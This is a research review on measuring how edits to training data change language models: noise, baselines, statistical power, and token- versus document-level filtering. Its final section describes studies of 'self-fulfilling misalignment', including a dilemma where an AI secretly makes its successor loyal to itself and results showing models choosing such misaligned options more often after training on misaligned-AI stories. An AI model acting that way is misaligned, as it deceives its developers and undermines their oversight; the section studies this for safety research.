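van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs differed in their starting parameters and in how the training text was shuffled. Average accuracy was mostly stable, but the models often disagreed on individual questions, with a kappa of only about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Two models can therefore have the same overall score and get quite different questions right. An intervention study that follows a few selected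 questions is more exposed to this noise than a benchmark average.

Two of the ten largest models were outliers, with sudden loss spikes and unusually low accuracy. If a fifth of runs failed this way, a comparison of two independent runs would include at least one failure 36% of the time. A researcher should decide in advance how to identify failed runs, preferably from the loss curve, and apply the same rule to the original and changed versions. Dropping runs because their target scores look odd would bias the result.

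Scores on the gender-bias tests also varied widely between runs. Van der Wal and colleagues think this reflects small benchmarks and poor test questions rather than real differences in bias. One of these tests, CrowS-Pairs, also gave unsteady scores in the Pythia pronoun experiment.

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten larger models, each with seven billion parameters, that differed only in their starting parameters. The table compares the training noise with the usual margin of error, which estimates how much a score would change with a different sample of similar questions.

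| Test | Questions | Standard deviation between runs | 95% margin of error from the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (everyday cause and effect) | 100 | 2.15 points | ±8.30 points |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 0.80 points | ±2.74 points |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.41 points | ±1.99 points |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 points | ±0.93 points |

The two columns measure different things. The margin of error shows how well a result would generalise to new questions. When the original and changed models answer the same questions, much of that uncertainty cancels out, but the training noise remains.

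Training noise can be larger than the usual error bar. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which concerns fine-tuning, found that it was about twice as large. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes large differences in benchmark accuracy among 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, even with the data order fixed. Noise estimates from one experiment are therefore only a rough guide to the noise in another.

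*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last 10% of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training on three non-overlapping sets of similar text. Scores on individual tests differed by up to 1.7 points, while the average over ten tests had a standard deviation of 0.1. A difference of that size on one test, after a late edit to a few documents, would therefore need strong support from repeated runs.

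Researchers who can do only a few training runs can roughly estimate the noise from the checkpoints of a single run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 one-billion-parameter models, varying the starting parameters in ten and the data order in the other ten. Tests whose scores varied more between runs generally also varied more between the final checkpoints of one run (R² of 0.82 and 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship). Variation between checkpoints can therefore help researchers choose a test, but it is less useful early in training, when scores also change because the model is learning quickly.

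### Accuracy and the probability of the right answer

Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 40% as the capital of France and "Lyon" 10% before an edit, then 25% and 12% afterwards. "Paris" is still the top answer, so accuracy has not changed, but the log-probability of "Paris" has fallen by ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 nats. On another question, where the two leading answers have probabilities of 21% and 20%, a tiny change could switch the top answer. Accuracy therefore hides large changes in probability when one answer leads by a wide margin and exaggerates small changes when the top two are close. A small token edit may lower the log-probability of many correct answers long before it changes which answer ranks first.

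Heineman and colleagues measured how much a finer score helps. They calculated a signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the largest gap between any two models by the variation between a model's final checkpoints. They then replaced accuracy and similar scores with bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂ p(right answer) / number of bytes in the answer

For one-billion-parameter models, this raised the ratio for the average of 30 tests from 10.0 to 31.5. The ratio rose from 6.6 to 44.8 on ARC Challenge, but only from 11.8 to 14.9 on HellaSwag.

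Madaan and colleagues also found that probability-based scores were less noisy, using the ratio of the average score to its standard deviation. This ratio overstates the advantage because it can be high even when the average is close to what guessing would give. On COPA, the ratio was 39 for accuracy and 662 for probability. Subtracting the 50% expected by chance from each average first reduces the ratios to about 14 and 46. With the same correction, the ratio for probability is slightly lower than for accuracy on PIQA, and the gap is larger on HellaSwag. A researcher should check which score is more sensitive on the test at hand, for example by comparing models already known to differ.

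Log-probability can also fall for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. An edit might make the word "Paris" rarer, or make the model less likely to answer in the expected format. A margin like the one in the grammar experiments, taken here over the strongest wrong answer, removes changes that affect all the answers equally:

margin = log p(right answer) − log p(strongest wrong answer)

In the example, the margin falls from ln(0.40/0.10) = 1.39 nats to ln(0.25/0.12) = 0.73. If both names had lost the same proportion of their probability, the margin would have stayed at 1.39.

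It is best to choose the main measure before the run and report accuracy alongside it. A clear fall in the margin shows that the text affected the model's preferences, but claiming that it changed the model's answers still requires a change in accuracy.

### A fair baseline for selected questions

Choosing questions by how the model answered them creates a bias, because some of those answers were lucky. Suppose that, across repeated runs, a model answers each of 600 questions correctly 95% of the time and each of another 400 correctly 30% of the time. In one run, it would answer about 690 correctly, 570 from the first group and 120 from the second. If a researcher selects those 690 and repeats the run without changing anything, the model will get only about 84% of them right.

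This kind of luck probably explains much of why the model scored only 78.0% to 89.8% after plain retraining on the multiple-choice questions that Nadkarni and colleagues selected. The bias also worked in reverse, since on questions chosen because the model still got them wrong, it scored 0% at the original checkpoint but 11.9% to 21.3% after retraining on the same text.

The table shows how far the choice of baseline changes the measured effect.

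| Experiment | Original checkpoint | Retrained, same text | Retrained, changed text | Effect against checkpoint | Effect against retrained run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, SciQ, removing BM25 documents | 100% | 80.6% | 50.6% | −49.4 | −30.0 |
| 7B, OpenBookQA, removing BM25 documents | 100% | 78.0% | 65.3% | −34.7 | −12.7 |
| 7B, SciQ, adding BM25 documents | 0% | 11.9% | 59.4% | +59.4 | +47.5 |
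| 1B, OpenBookQA, adding DPR documents | 0% | 15.2% | 13.6% | +13.6 | −1.6 |

In the second row, the wrong baseline nearly triples the effect. In the last, it turns a slight fall into an apparent gain.

The pronoun study needed the same precaution. The researchers had kept only pairs that showed the bias, so measured bias started at 100 points by definition, and some of it would probably disappear in a run with no edit.

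A researcher with enough computing time can reduce the problem further by training several models on the original text, using some to choose the questions and others as the baseline. Keeping only the questions that most of the selection models answer correctly would also exclude more of those answered correctly by luck.

### How many questions are enough

The seven-billion-parameter pronoun study had 29 target pairs for majority-male professions and 18 for majority-female ones. With 18 pairs, a single changed answer moves the score by 5.6 points. By contrast, the largest experiment that removed ParaRel facts had 367 targets.

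Suppose two models are compared, and every answer that changes between them changes in the same direction. If both directions were equally likely, this would happen about 3% of the time with six changed answers (2 × 1/2⁶) and about 6% of the time with five. The comparison therefore needs at least six changed answers to pass the usual 5% threshold.

| Target items | Value of one item | Smallest change that could pass (six items) |
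|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5.6 points | 33.3 points |
| 29 | 3.4 points | 20.7 points |
| 367 | 0.3 points | 1.6 points |

If noise also moves some answers in the opposite direction, the net change has to be larger. Averaging several runs gives a more precise score for the same 18 pairs, but it does not show whether the result would hold for other professions or sentences.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) explains how to plan for this. Power is the probability that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers often aim for power of at least 80%, and call the smallest effect an experiment can detect with that power the minimum detectable effect.

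In one example, Card and colleagues consider two models that answer the same 500 questions, where the second model's true accuracy is 2 points higher. Both models are right or both are wrong on 90% of the questions, only the second is right on 6%, and only the first is right on 4%. They simulate this comparison many times and apply a significance test to each simulation. The test detects the difference in only about 25% of the simulations, and this share is its power. With 2,000 questions, the power rises to nearly 80%.

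Low power also makes published effects look larger than they are. In the 500-question example, only unusually large differences are significant, so the significant ones average about 4 points, 1.9 times the true effect. With 2,000 questions, they average only 1.1 times the true effect. A striking result from 18 items may reflect a real effect but greatly overstate its size.

Agreement between the models matters as much as the number of questions. If the two models agreed on 97.5% of questions instead of 90%, 500 questions would be enough to detect the 2-point difference. One way to raise agreement is to start both runs from the same late checkpoint, so the models have less training in which to diverge. PolyPythias shows that models from independent training runs can disagree far more.

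### How many runs are enough

Card and colleagues compare two finished models, so their calculation leaves out training noise. They note that researchers had not reported enough about that noise to include it. Even with a thousand test questions, comparing one pair of models provides evidence about only one pair of training runs.

Dai and colleagues applied an exact sign-flip test to the differences between their paired runs. If the choice of sentences to remove made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to favour either version. Five pairs have 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of signs, and only one has every pair favouring the predicted version. The smallest possible one-sided p-value, the probability of such an extreme result by chance, is therefore 1/32, or 0.031, which is the value they obtained. With three pairs, the smallest p-value this test can give is 1/8, or 0.125, so the result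 would miss the 5% threshold even if all three pairs favoured the predicted version.

The limit is stricter for studies that test many hypotheses. A common correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 15 grammatical patterns, each pattern would need a p-value below 0.0033, which takes at least nine pairs. Dai and colleagues' result is more convincing than any single p-value because the extra loss of accuracy appeared in all 15 patterns. However, the patterns shared the same five starting points and one data order, so the 15 results are not independent.

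A sign-flip test assumes little about the noise. A t-test, which assumes that scores follow a bell curve, also uses the size of the differences. This table gives the smallest effect that a two-sided t-test would detect with 80% power at the 5% threshold if independent runs had a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Runs of each version | Smallest detectable effect (t-test) | Smallest one-sided p-value if paired (sign-flip test) |
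|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 6 points | 1/8 |
| 5 | About 4 points | 1/32 |
| 10 | About 2.7 points | 1/1,024 |

Nadkarni and colleagues ran each version three or five times. Three runs were plenty for their largest effects. For example, the larger model's MMLU accuracy fell 38 points after BM25 removal, far more than the standard deviations of 3.7 and 2.1 points. Three runs are much less adequate for an effect of a few points, which is all that many token edits can be expected to produce.

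### Reading a result near zero

When an edit produces no visible effect, the researcher should first check whether the model learned something different from the edited text. Soon after training on the edited stretch, a model that saw "Madrid" in place of "Paris" should predict the altered sentences better than the original model does. The researcher can also test new sentences with the same pattern, in case the model only memorised the altered ones. If neither test shows a difference, the edit may not have reached the model because of a programming error or wrong token positions, or it may have been too weak to teach the model anything measurable. In either case, the experiment has not tested whether the altered pattern affects the target behaviour.

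If the local test shows a difference, the next step is to report the effect with an interval. For example, removing the documents that DPR found for MMLU changed the smaller model's average accuracy from 89.8% to 86.0%. The standard deviations over three runs were 0.8 and 2.8 points. A t-test that allows for unequal variances gives a 95% interval from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 3. The data are compatible with no effect and with a substantial one, so it would be wrong to conclude that the documents did not matter.

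The interval should come with the smallest effect the experiment could reliably have detected. The single-passage study gave this figure for each passage. The calculation should use the noise between repeated runs and a threshold chosen beforehand. Card and colleagues warn against calculating power from the observed effect, because that only restates the p-value. With that method, a result close to zero would always make the experiment look weak, however many runs and questions it had.

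To claim that an edit had no important effect, a researcher has to say how large an important effect would be, preferably before training. Suppose the threshold is 3 points. An interval from −1 to +2 for the effect supports the claim, while one from −8 to +7 is too wide to support or refute it. Even the narrower interval applies only to that edit in that stretch of training.

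## Filtering tokens and filtering documents compared on one target

Most of the experiments so far used only one level of intervention. They also differed in their models, targets and tests, so comparing a token edit in one with a document removal in another tells us little about the levels. Rathi and Radford filtered both tokens and documents for the same target. They tried to train models that know little medicine but still know biology, using transformers of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters trained from scratch on FineWeb-Edu.

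### Labelling medical text

Their definition of medicine follows the exams they used as tests. It includes symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology, but not psychiatry, public health, pregnancy or non-medical biochemistry.

To label documents, they asked a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4, whether each document in a sample was about medicine. To label tokens, which was harder, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They used other language models to describe these features and pick out the medical ones, and 600 remained after a quality check. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated at least one, even weakly, and was next to a token already labelled medical. The second rule extends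 the label from a keyword such as "catheter" to a phrase such as "insert the catheter".

Running the autoencoder on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so Rathi and Radford trained a small classifier to reproduce its labels. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, because "virus" might refer to an illness or to a computer program. On held-out web pages, the token classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). The document classifier, built on the same small language model, reached 0.941.

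Document filtering removed the documents that the classifier flagged. Token filtering either masked the loss on medical tokens or replaced those tokens with placeholders, a method called removal.

### How much biology each filter cost

A stricter filter removes more medical text but also more biology text. To compare this trade-off for token and document filtering, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models with each kind of filter. They varied the classifier's threshold so that the filter removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, then measured the models' loss on medical papers and on biology papers.

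Token filtering had the better trade-off throughout. When a token-filtered model and a document-filtered model predicted medical papers equally badly, the token-filtered model predicted biology papers better. Matching the models this way is fairer than comparing one setting of each filter, since a filter can look stronger at a single setting just because it is stricter.

### A compute slowdown of 7,000

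It is hard to tell from a difference in loss how much medical ability a model lacks. Rathi and Radford therefore converted the difference into compute, the amount of calculation used in training:

slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

Suppose a filtered model trained with 900 units of compute has a medical loss of 3.0, and an unfiltered model reaches the same loss with 30 units. The slowdown is 900/30 = 30. The researchers estimated the compute an unfiltered model needs by training unfiltered models of several sizes and interpolating between them.

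For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect in larger models.

These slowdowns can also be expressed as differences in model size. Rathi and Radford trained each model on an amount of text roughly proportional to its size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the parameter count. A 30-fold slowdown therefore corresponds to a model about 5.5 times smaller (√30). On medical text, the document-filtered model was about as good as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters.

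By the same calculation, a slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters, smaller than any in the main series. The researchers list settings for a 13-million-parameter model, so they may have used that as a reference point, or they may have extrapolated. Either way, the 7,000 figure is less certain than the 30.

The slowdown also makes the gap between the methods look larger than the gap in loss. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, approximately in proportion to compute^(−α) for some small α, so the filtered model's loss is higher than that of an unfiltered model of the same size by a factor of slowdown^α. With an invented α of 0.05, a slowdown of 30 would mean a loss 19% higher, and a slowdown of 7,000 would mean a loss 56% higher. The second slowdown is more than 200 times the first, but the increase in loss is only about three times as large.

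### Exams, health questions and refusals

Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned the largest models on multiple-choice questions. All the filtered models then scored close to guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on MedQA-USMLE and on the medical part of MMLU. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other subjects. These results confirm that filtering removed usable knowledge, but the scores are too close to guessing to tell how much more one method removed than another.

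Claude Sonnet 4 then judged the models' answers to common health questions. According to the main text, token filtering made answers 10 times less likely to be correct and 4 times less likely to be relevant or coherent, but the chart's caption gives factors of up to 20 and 3. Document filtering had a smaller effect. The document-filtered model attributed botulism in adults to contaminated food, though it named the wrong bacteria, while the model trained with loss masking attributed it to bullying and social media.

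A developer might still want a model without medical knowledge to recognise and refuse medical questions. Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning the models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused held-out health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The loss-masked model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. It distinguished them better when trained to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence.

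Rathi and Radford suggest that the models learned to separate words they had been trained to predict from words they had not. Tests on their smallest models fit this explanation. The token-filtered models could tell medical text from other text about as well as the unfiltered model, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Unfamiliar words are therefore a possible confound for causal research. A model might fail a medical question because it lacks the relevant fact, or because the question is full of words it has hardly been trained on.

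### Why finer filtering was stronger

Medical text is scattered through the corpus. According to the token classifier, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, and 37% were more than 10% medical. The remaining 40% or so contained a small amount of medical text, as in an article on indoor farming that mentions E. coli and salmonella. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only half of the tokens in those were medical.

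To see how this affects the trade-off, suppose a corpus has one clinical article that is half medical and ten general articles that are 5% medical, each 1,000 tokens long.

| Filter | Medical tokens removed | Other tokens removed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the clinical article | 500 of 1,000 | 500 |
| Remove all 11 articles | 1,000 of 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Remove medical tokens (with no labelling errors) | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0 |

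The document filter must either leave half of the medical text in place or delete the entire corpus. The token filter doesn't have this limitation, so it can remove more of the medical text while keeping more of everything else. Token-level interventions are therefore not inherently weak.

Token filtering should have less of an advantage when the relevant documents contain little besides the target material. *DETER* tests such a case with gradient ascent, which adjusts a model to make it predict a text worse. The researchers applied it either to whole documents from the most medical 5% of the corpus or only to the medical tokens in them. Acting on tokens did less damage to biology but made the medical knowledge easier to restore. Restoring it took 2.4 to 2.9 times as much medical text as after document filtering alone, compared with 3.05 times when the researchers applied gradient ascent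 to whole documents. Errors in the token labels may explain part of this difference.

### Problems for a causal interpretation

Rathi and Radford wanted to know which filter works better, and their sweep shows which one does for this target. Testing whether granularity itself causes the difference would require more closely matched runs.

In the main experiments, the researchers set each classifier's threshold to maximize its F1 score, without matching the amount of text removed. The filters behind the 30-fold and 7,000-fold slowdowns may therefore have differed in how much text they removed as well as in granularity. The sweep at 521 million parameters covers the same range of removal amounts for token and document filtering, but it does not show how large the gap would be at 1.8 billion.

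The token classifier also learned from the autoencoder's labels, while the document classifier learned from Claude's. This difference is probably not the main reason for the result. Rathi and Radford also trained token classifiers on Claude's sentence or document labels, giving each token the label of its sentence or document, and the filters were only slightly less effective.

More seriously, the loss on medical papers favours the token methods, as Rathi and Radford acknowledge. Both methods stop training the model to predict the tokens on which this test measures loss. The frequency confound appears again here, affecting the vocabulary of a whole subject. The exams are a better guide to knowledge because the questions include the possible answers, although unfamiliar words could still make them harder.

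In *DETER*, a token-filtered model with a billion parameters needed fine-tuning on only 230,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The document-filtered model needed 100,000. Even 230,000 tokens, about the length of two novels, can cover only a tiny part of medicine, so the models were probably adjusting partly to the papers' vocabulary and style. But after much longer fine-tuning, the token-filtered model still did worse than the document-filtered one on medical questions, so vocabulary and style do not account for the whole difference between the two filters.

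Rathi and Radford did not run a matched random control that masked an equal number of tokens from unrelated subjects. Their closest test flipped some of the token labels at random, so that the filter missed some medical tokens and caught some non-medical ones. Even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective, so the choice of tokens mattered, and training on fewer tokens overall would not explain the results.

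Even a perfectly controlled version would show only that medical text as a whole contributes to medical ability. The edit works on individual tokens but targets medical content in general, so it cannot isolate a single relationship, such as the one between insulin and diabetes.

The effect also depends on when filtering begins. In models of up to 521 million parameters, loss masking was about 10 times less effective when it began after 40% of training. An experiment that starts filtering from a late checkpoint could therefore show a much smaller effect than one that filters from the start.

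To compare token and document filtering more directly, a researcher could use the same token classifier for both. One run would mask the medical tokens. Another would remove the documents with the highest share of medical tokens until it had lost as many medical tokens as the first. The document run would also lose some non-medical text, so a third run could mask the medical tokens and remove an equal amount of similar non-medical text.

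### A partial replication

*DETER* repeats part of the medical experiment with new models of up to a billion parameters. Its document filter removed 20% of all tokens. Its token filter hid 15% in the three smaller models and 20% in the largest, so the two filters affected equal shares of the tokens only in the largest model. The researchers measured the models' loss on the correct answers to medical and biology questions. The table shows how much each filter raised that loss above the unfiltered model's. The last two columns give the medical rise divided by the biology rise.

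| Parameters | Medicine, documents | Medicine, tokens | Biology, documents | Biology, tokens | Ratio, documents | Ratio, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 2.39 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 2.47 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 2.61 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 1.03 billion | 1.27 | 3.04 | 0.44 | 1.01 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

Token filtering did 1.7 to 2.4 times as much damage to medicine as document filtering, without filtering a larger share of tokens. This supports the finding that token filtering can be stronger. But token filtering also increased the damage to biology by almost the same factor, so these results do not show that it was more selective.

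They do not contradict Rathi and Radford's result either. The replication used only one document threshold, and a stricter document filter might have harmed biology more for the same damage to medicine. Its document classifier was also less accurate, with an F1 score of 0.78 on its own test documents, and the researchers pretrained only one model for each setting.

The two studies differ more on how hard the knowledge is to restore. Rathi and Radford's figures imply that their largest token-removal model needed nearly nine times as much medical text as the document-filtered model to match an unfiltered model's loss. In the replication, the factor rose from 1.26 in the smallest model to 2.16 in the largest. The original study's largest model was almost twice as big as the replication's, and the training methods differed. Both differences may explain part of the gap.

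### A matched comparison in chess

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* compares token filtering with document filtering when both leave the same share of the target data. The models learned to predict moves in chess games, and the target skill was responding legally to check. In one version, the researchers masked the loss on most replies to check. In the other, they replaced whole games that contained a check with other games until the same share of replies to check remained. A program can identify every check, so neither version had classifier errors.

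Removing games and masking moves made in check both delayed the model's skill at predicting those moves. The researchers measured the delay by how well a model had to predict other moves before it reached a given level on moves in check. Removing games caused 78% to 87% as much delay as masking, while masking an equal share of random moves caused none. The two methods were similarly strong when matched on the amount of target text. This suggests that much of token filtering's advantage in the medical study came from filtering medical text that the document filter missed.

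Removing documents had much larger side effects than masking tokens. Almost all chess games contain a check, and the researchers' formula implies that games without one make up only about 6% of the data. To keep 10% of the replies to check, they had to discard more than 99% of the games that contained one, or about 94% of all the text. Masking the same share of replies affected about 6% of the moves.

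The chess experiments also help explain why filtering has a larger effect on better models. Part of the skill of replying to check comes from the rest of the training data, such as positions in which the king is not in check, and that part matters less as the model improves. The researchers estimated the odds that a model never trained on replies to check would choose a legal reply over one that leaves the king in danger. Over the course of training, these odds fell from about one-seventh to one-seventieth of the odds for a normally trained model with the same general ability. Removing the same text can therefore have a much larger measured effect late in training than early on.

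It is uncertain whether this pattern will continue in much larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models might learn from the few examples a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also treats as an open question whether such models will need more extensive filtering.

### Behaviours that neither level removed

Medicine is a favourable target because it has its own vocabulary and many dedicated documents, whereas habits of style and tone are more widely spread. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried to remove such habits from a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model by changing the data used to fine-tune it as an assistant. They used several methods to rank 25,000 training examples by their likely contribution to each habit, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again.

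For most habits, including presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Refusing harmful requests was the main exception. When the researchers tried a token-level edit, deleting the asterisks that mark bold text from every example, the model used bold in just as many of its answers.

Ranking did help in a separate test, in which the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the half of the data that a language model judged most responsible for the misalignment lowered the rate to zero, while removing a random half lowered it only to 13.9%.

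Rosser and Lee suspect that the habits were already present before fine-tuning and that almost any assistant data would bring them out. Models fine-tuned only on coding problems showed them too, though some of the habits were weaker and refusals did not increase. If this explanation is right, the relevant evidence was in the earlier training data, which neither intervention changed.

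## Choosing a level for a new question

The choice between editing tokens and removing documents depends mostly on how precisely a researcher can state the hypothesis and how much of the relevant text an edit can cover. The medical and chess comparisons give no general reason to prefer one over the other.

### Starting small

When the aim is to explain a behaviour, it makes sense to start with the smallest edit that could work and enlarge it only if the results justify doing so.

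1. Write the hypothesis as a relation in the text. "The model learned geography from travel writing" only names a kind of document. "The model learned that Athens is the capital of Greece from documents that name both" identifies the words to separate and the question whose answer should change.

2. Find the smallest edit that breaks the relation. Every extra token changed adds another possible explanation, but hiding "Greece" does little if the next sentence calls Athens "the Greek capital". As part of their relevance check, Nadkarni and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether a document contained enough information for an educated guess at the answer. Asking the same about a sample of edited documents would show, before any training, whether the edit works.

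3. Estimate how many instances the edit reaches. Suppose a matching rule finds 1,800 documents that state the fact. Another 40,000 mention Athens but not Greece, and six out of a sample of 400 of these convey the fact in other words. That suggests the rule misses about 600 documents, so the edit reaches roughly 75% of the instances. Sampling from the whole corpus would be less useful, because the sample would probably contain no missed documents at all.

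4. Pilot the edit on a short stretch of training, with several runs of each version and a score based on probabilities. The stretch should come while the model is still learning the behaviour. In Nadkarni and colleagues' studies of facts, at least 80% of the items that counted as learned were already correct by step 4,000 in the smaller model and step 3,000 in the larger one. A later pilot would have had few targets left.

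5. If nothing moves, check that the edit took hold, by measuring how well the model predicts the edited passages.

6. Raise the dose before changing the unit. The researcher can widen the matching rule, edit a longer stretch or start earlier, and each of these still tests the same relation. Switching to whole documents changes the dose and the hypothesis together, so a new effect could come from either.

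*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) automated the search for a sufficient dose of inserted text. Every 1,000 training steps, a program measured the likelihood the model assigned to a set of invented facts, then adjusted how often those facts appeared in later training text. By the end, the model assigned the facts a likelihood of 0.05, against a target of 0.08, and answered 25% of questions about them correctly. A similar program could increase the share of instances edited until the model's behaviour changes.

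If an edit changes nearly every instance of a relation and the model learns the change, but a well-powered experiment still finds no effect on the behavior being studied, the relation was probably not necessary for that behavior during that stretch of training. Removing documents can then help in the search for a different cause.

### Starting with documents

Some hypotheses can't be tested with a small edit. The evidence for a habit such as presenting both sides of an issue is in the way whole passages are argued, not in a short list of words. Removing or replacing documents can at least show whether a body of text matters before anyone tries to work out which part is responsible.

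Documents are also the better starting point when nobody can label the relevant tokens reliably. Even small labelling errors made Rathi and Radford's medical token filter much weaker. A person or a language model can often identify a document's topic more easily than its relevant tokens.

A developer who wants to prevent a capability can also start by removing documents, because it matters less which part of the removed text produced the capability. The reason to start there is convenience, though, since token filtering did better in the medical study.

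### Reading a small edit and a large removal together

Running both interventions on the same stretch of training, with the same target items, gives more information than running either alone. Nadkarni and colleagues similarly compared two document replacements, using the larger one to find out how far accuracy could fall.

The effect of a large removal is not a strict upper bound on the effect of a small edit, because the removal's confounds can push accuracy either way. Suppose that losing the relation lowers accuracy by 15 points and losing other useful text lowers it by 20, but the removal also takes out competing wrong answers, which raises it by 25. Accuracy then falls by only 10 points, less than the 15-point fall from the small edit. The smaller effect is therefore not necessarily a share of the larger one. If accuracy falls from 90% to 75% after the small edit and to 30% after the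 large removal, it doesn't follow that the relation accounts for 15 of the 60 points, or a quarter.

Removing data can push a score in an unwanted direction. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, reports that training GPT-4.1 on a set of harmless conversations raised its misalignment score by 0.13, while training on a random half of the set raised it by 0.21. On a different test, the random half was also the worst of four versions of the data for three out of four models. If removing text at random can increase misalignment, that effect can hide the benefit of removing text that causes misalignment.

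The share can also mislead when several sources in the text contain the same fact, because removing one may have no effect while removing all of them eliminates the fact. The table lists suggested next steps for each combination of results.

| Small edit | Large removal | Possible explanation | Next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Larger effect | The relation is one of several sources, or the removal has harmful side effects | An intermediate removal, with a matched random control |
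| No effect | Effect | Other text can replace the relation, or a confound caused the effect | The large removal, with only the relation put back |
| Effect | No effect | Side effects of the removal cancel out, or the edit added contrary evidence | An edit that hides words instead of swapping them |
| No effect | No effect | Earlier text had already taught the behaviour, or the test is too noisy | The same edit from an earlier checkpoint |

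An especially informative test is to start from the heavily reduced text and put back only the relation, in short passages that state the fact. If accuracy recovers, the relation is enough to teach the fact, even though the model did not need it when other sources were available.

### Does text about misbehaving AI make models misbehave?

Stories and articles about AI systems that deceive or overpower people are common online. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes the concern that models trained on these texts may come to act the same way, an effect researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment. The subject is spread throughout these texts, so a document-level experiment was a reasonable first step.

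In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mid-training text. They tested the models on 4,174 dilemmas, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI. A language model wrote 2,671 of the dilemmas from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 from a textbook.

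For one model, the researchers filtered out documents about AI. The filter flagged any document that contained a term such as "OpenAI", "Skynet" or "large language models", or that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "dangerous". This removed 9.30% of the pretraining text and 7.88% of the mid-training text, which the researchers replaced by repeating text they had kept.

For other models, the researchers kept all the original text and added synthetic documents about AIs in situations like those in the article questions. In one set of documents the AI chose the misaligned action, and in the other it chose the aligned one. They wrote no documents for the textbook questions. When spread throughout training, the documents made up about 1% of the tokens. When the researchers added the documents later in training, they used about 500 million tokens of them, either during mid-training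 or in an extra billion tokens at the end. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| AI documents filtered out | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added in mid-training | 67.2% | 59.8% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% |
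| Aligned-AI documents added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Aligned-AI documents added in mid-training | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Aligned-AI documents added at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Filtering had a large effect, but this does not show that descriptions of misbehaviour were responsible. The filter also removed technical writing about machine learning and a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a networking course. Tice and colleagues did not train a model with an equal amount of other text removed.

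The baseline may also exaggerate the effect. The researchers averaged each score over both orders of the two options, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest bias towards one position, which could have raised its score towards 50%. They trained only one model for each version of the text, so their standard errors of up to 2 points reflect variation between prompts, not between training runs.

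The documents added at the end give clearer evidence. The two models trained on them started from the same checkpoint and saw the same amount of synthetic text about the same questions, but one chose the misaligned option 73.5% of the time and the other 0.9%. Training noise is very unlikely to produce a gap that large, and the gap was nearly as large on the textbook questions. Descriptions of how AIs behave can therefore strongly affect how a model answers this kind of question.

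Timing mattered a great deal. Adding misaligned-AI documents throughout training took about ten times as much synthetic text as adding them late, but raised the score on article questions by only 6 points and barely changed it on textbook questions. After further training to turn the models into assistants, this effect reversed. With no system prompt, the model trained on these documents throughout chose the misaligned option on 26.9% of article questions, compared with 34.9% for the unfiltered model. The two models trained on them late still did worse than the unfiltered one, at 44.6% and 45.7%. The benefit of filtering was 4 points after this training, down from 14.

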